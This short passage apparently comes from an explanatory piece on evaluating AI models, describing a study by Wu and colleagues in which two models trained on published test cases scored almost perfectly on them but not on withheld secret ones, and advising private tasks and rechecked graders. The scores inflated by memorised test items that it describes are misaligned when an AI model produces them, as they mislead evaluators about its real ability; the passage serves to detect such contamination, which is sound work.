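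The firm must keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Wu and colleagues published some of their cases and kept the rest secret. When they had two models memorise the published cases, both did almost perfectly on those but not on the secret ones, so a firm that also kept some cases secret could detect memorisation. The firm should also recheck its graders for each new model, because they may miss more mistakes when a model is more fluent.
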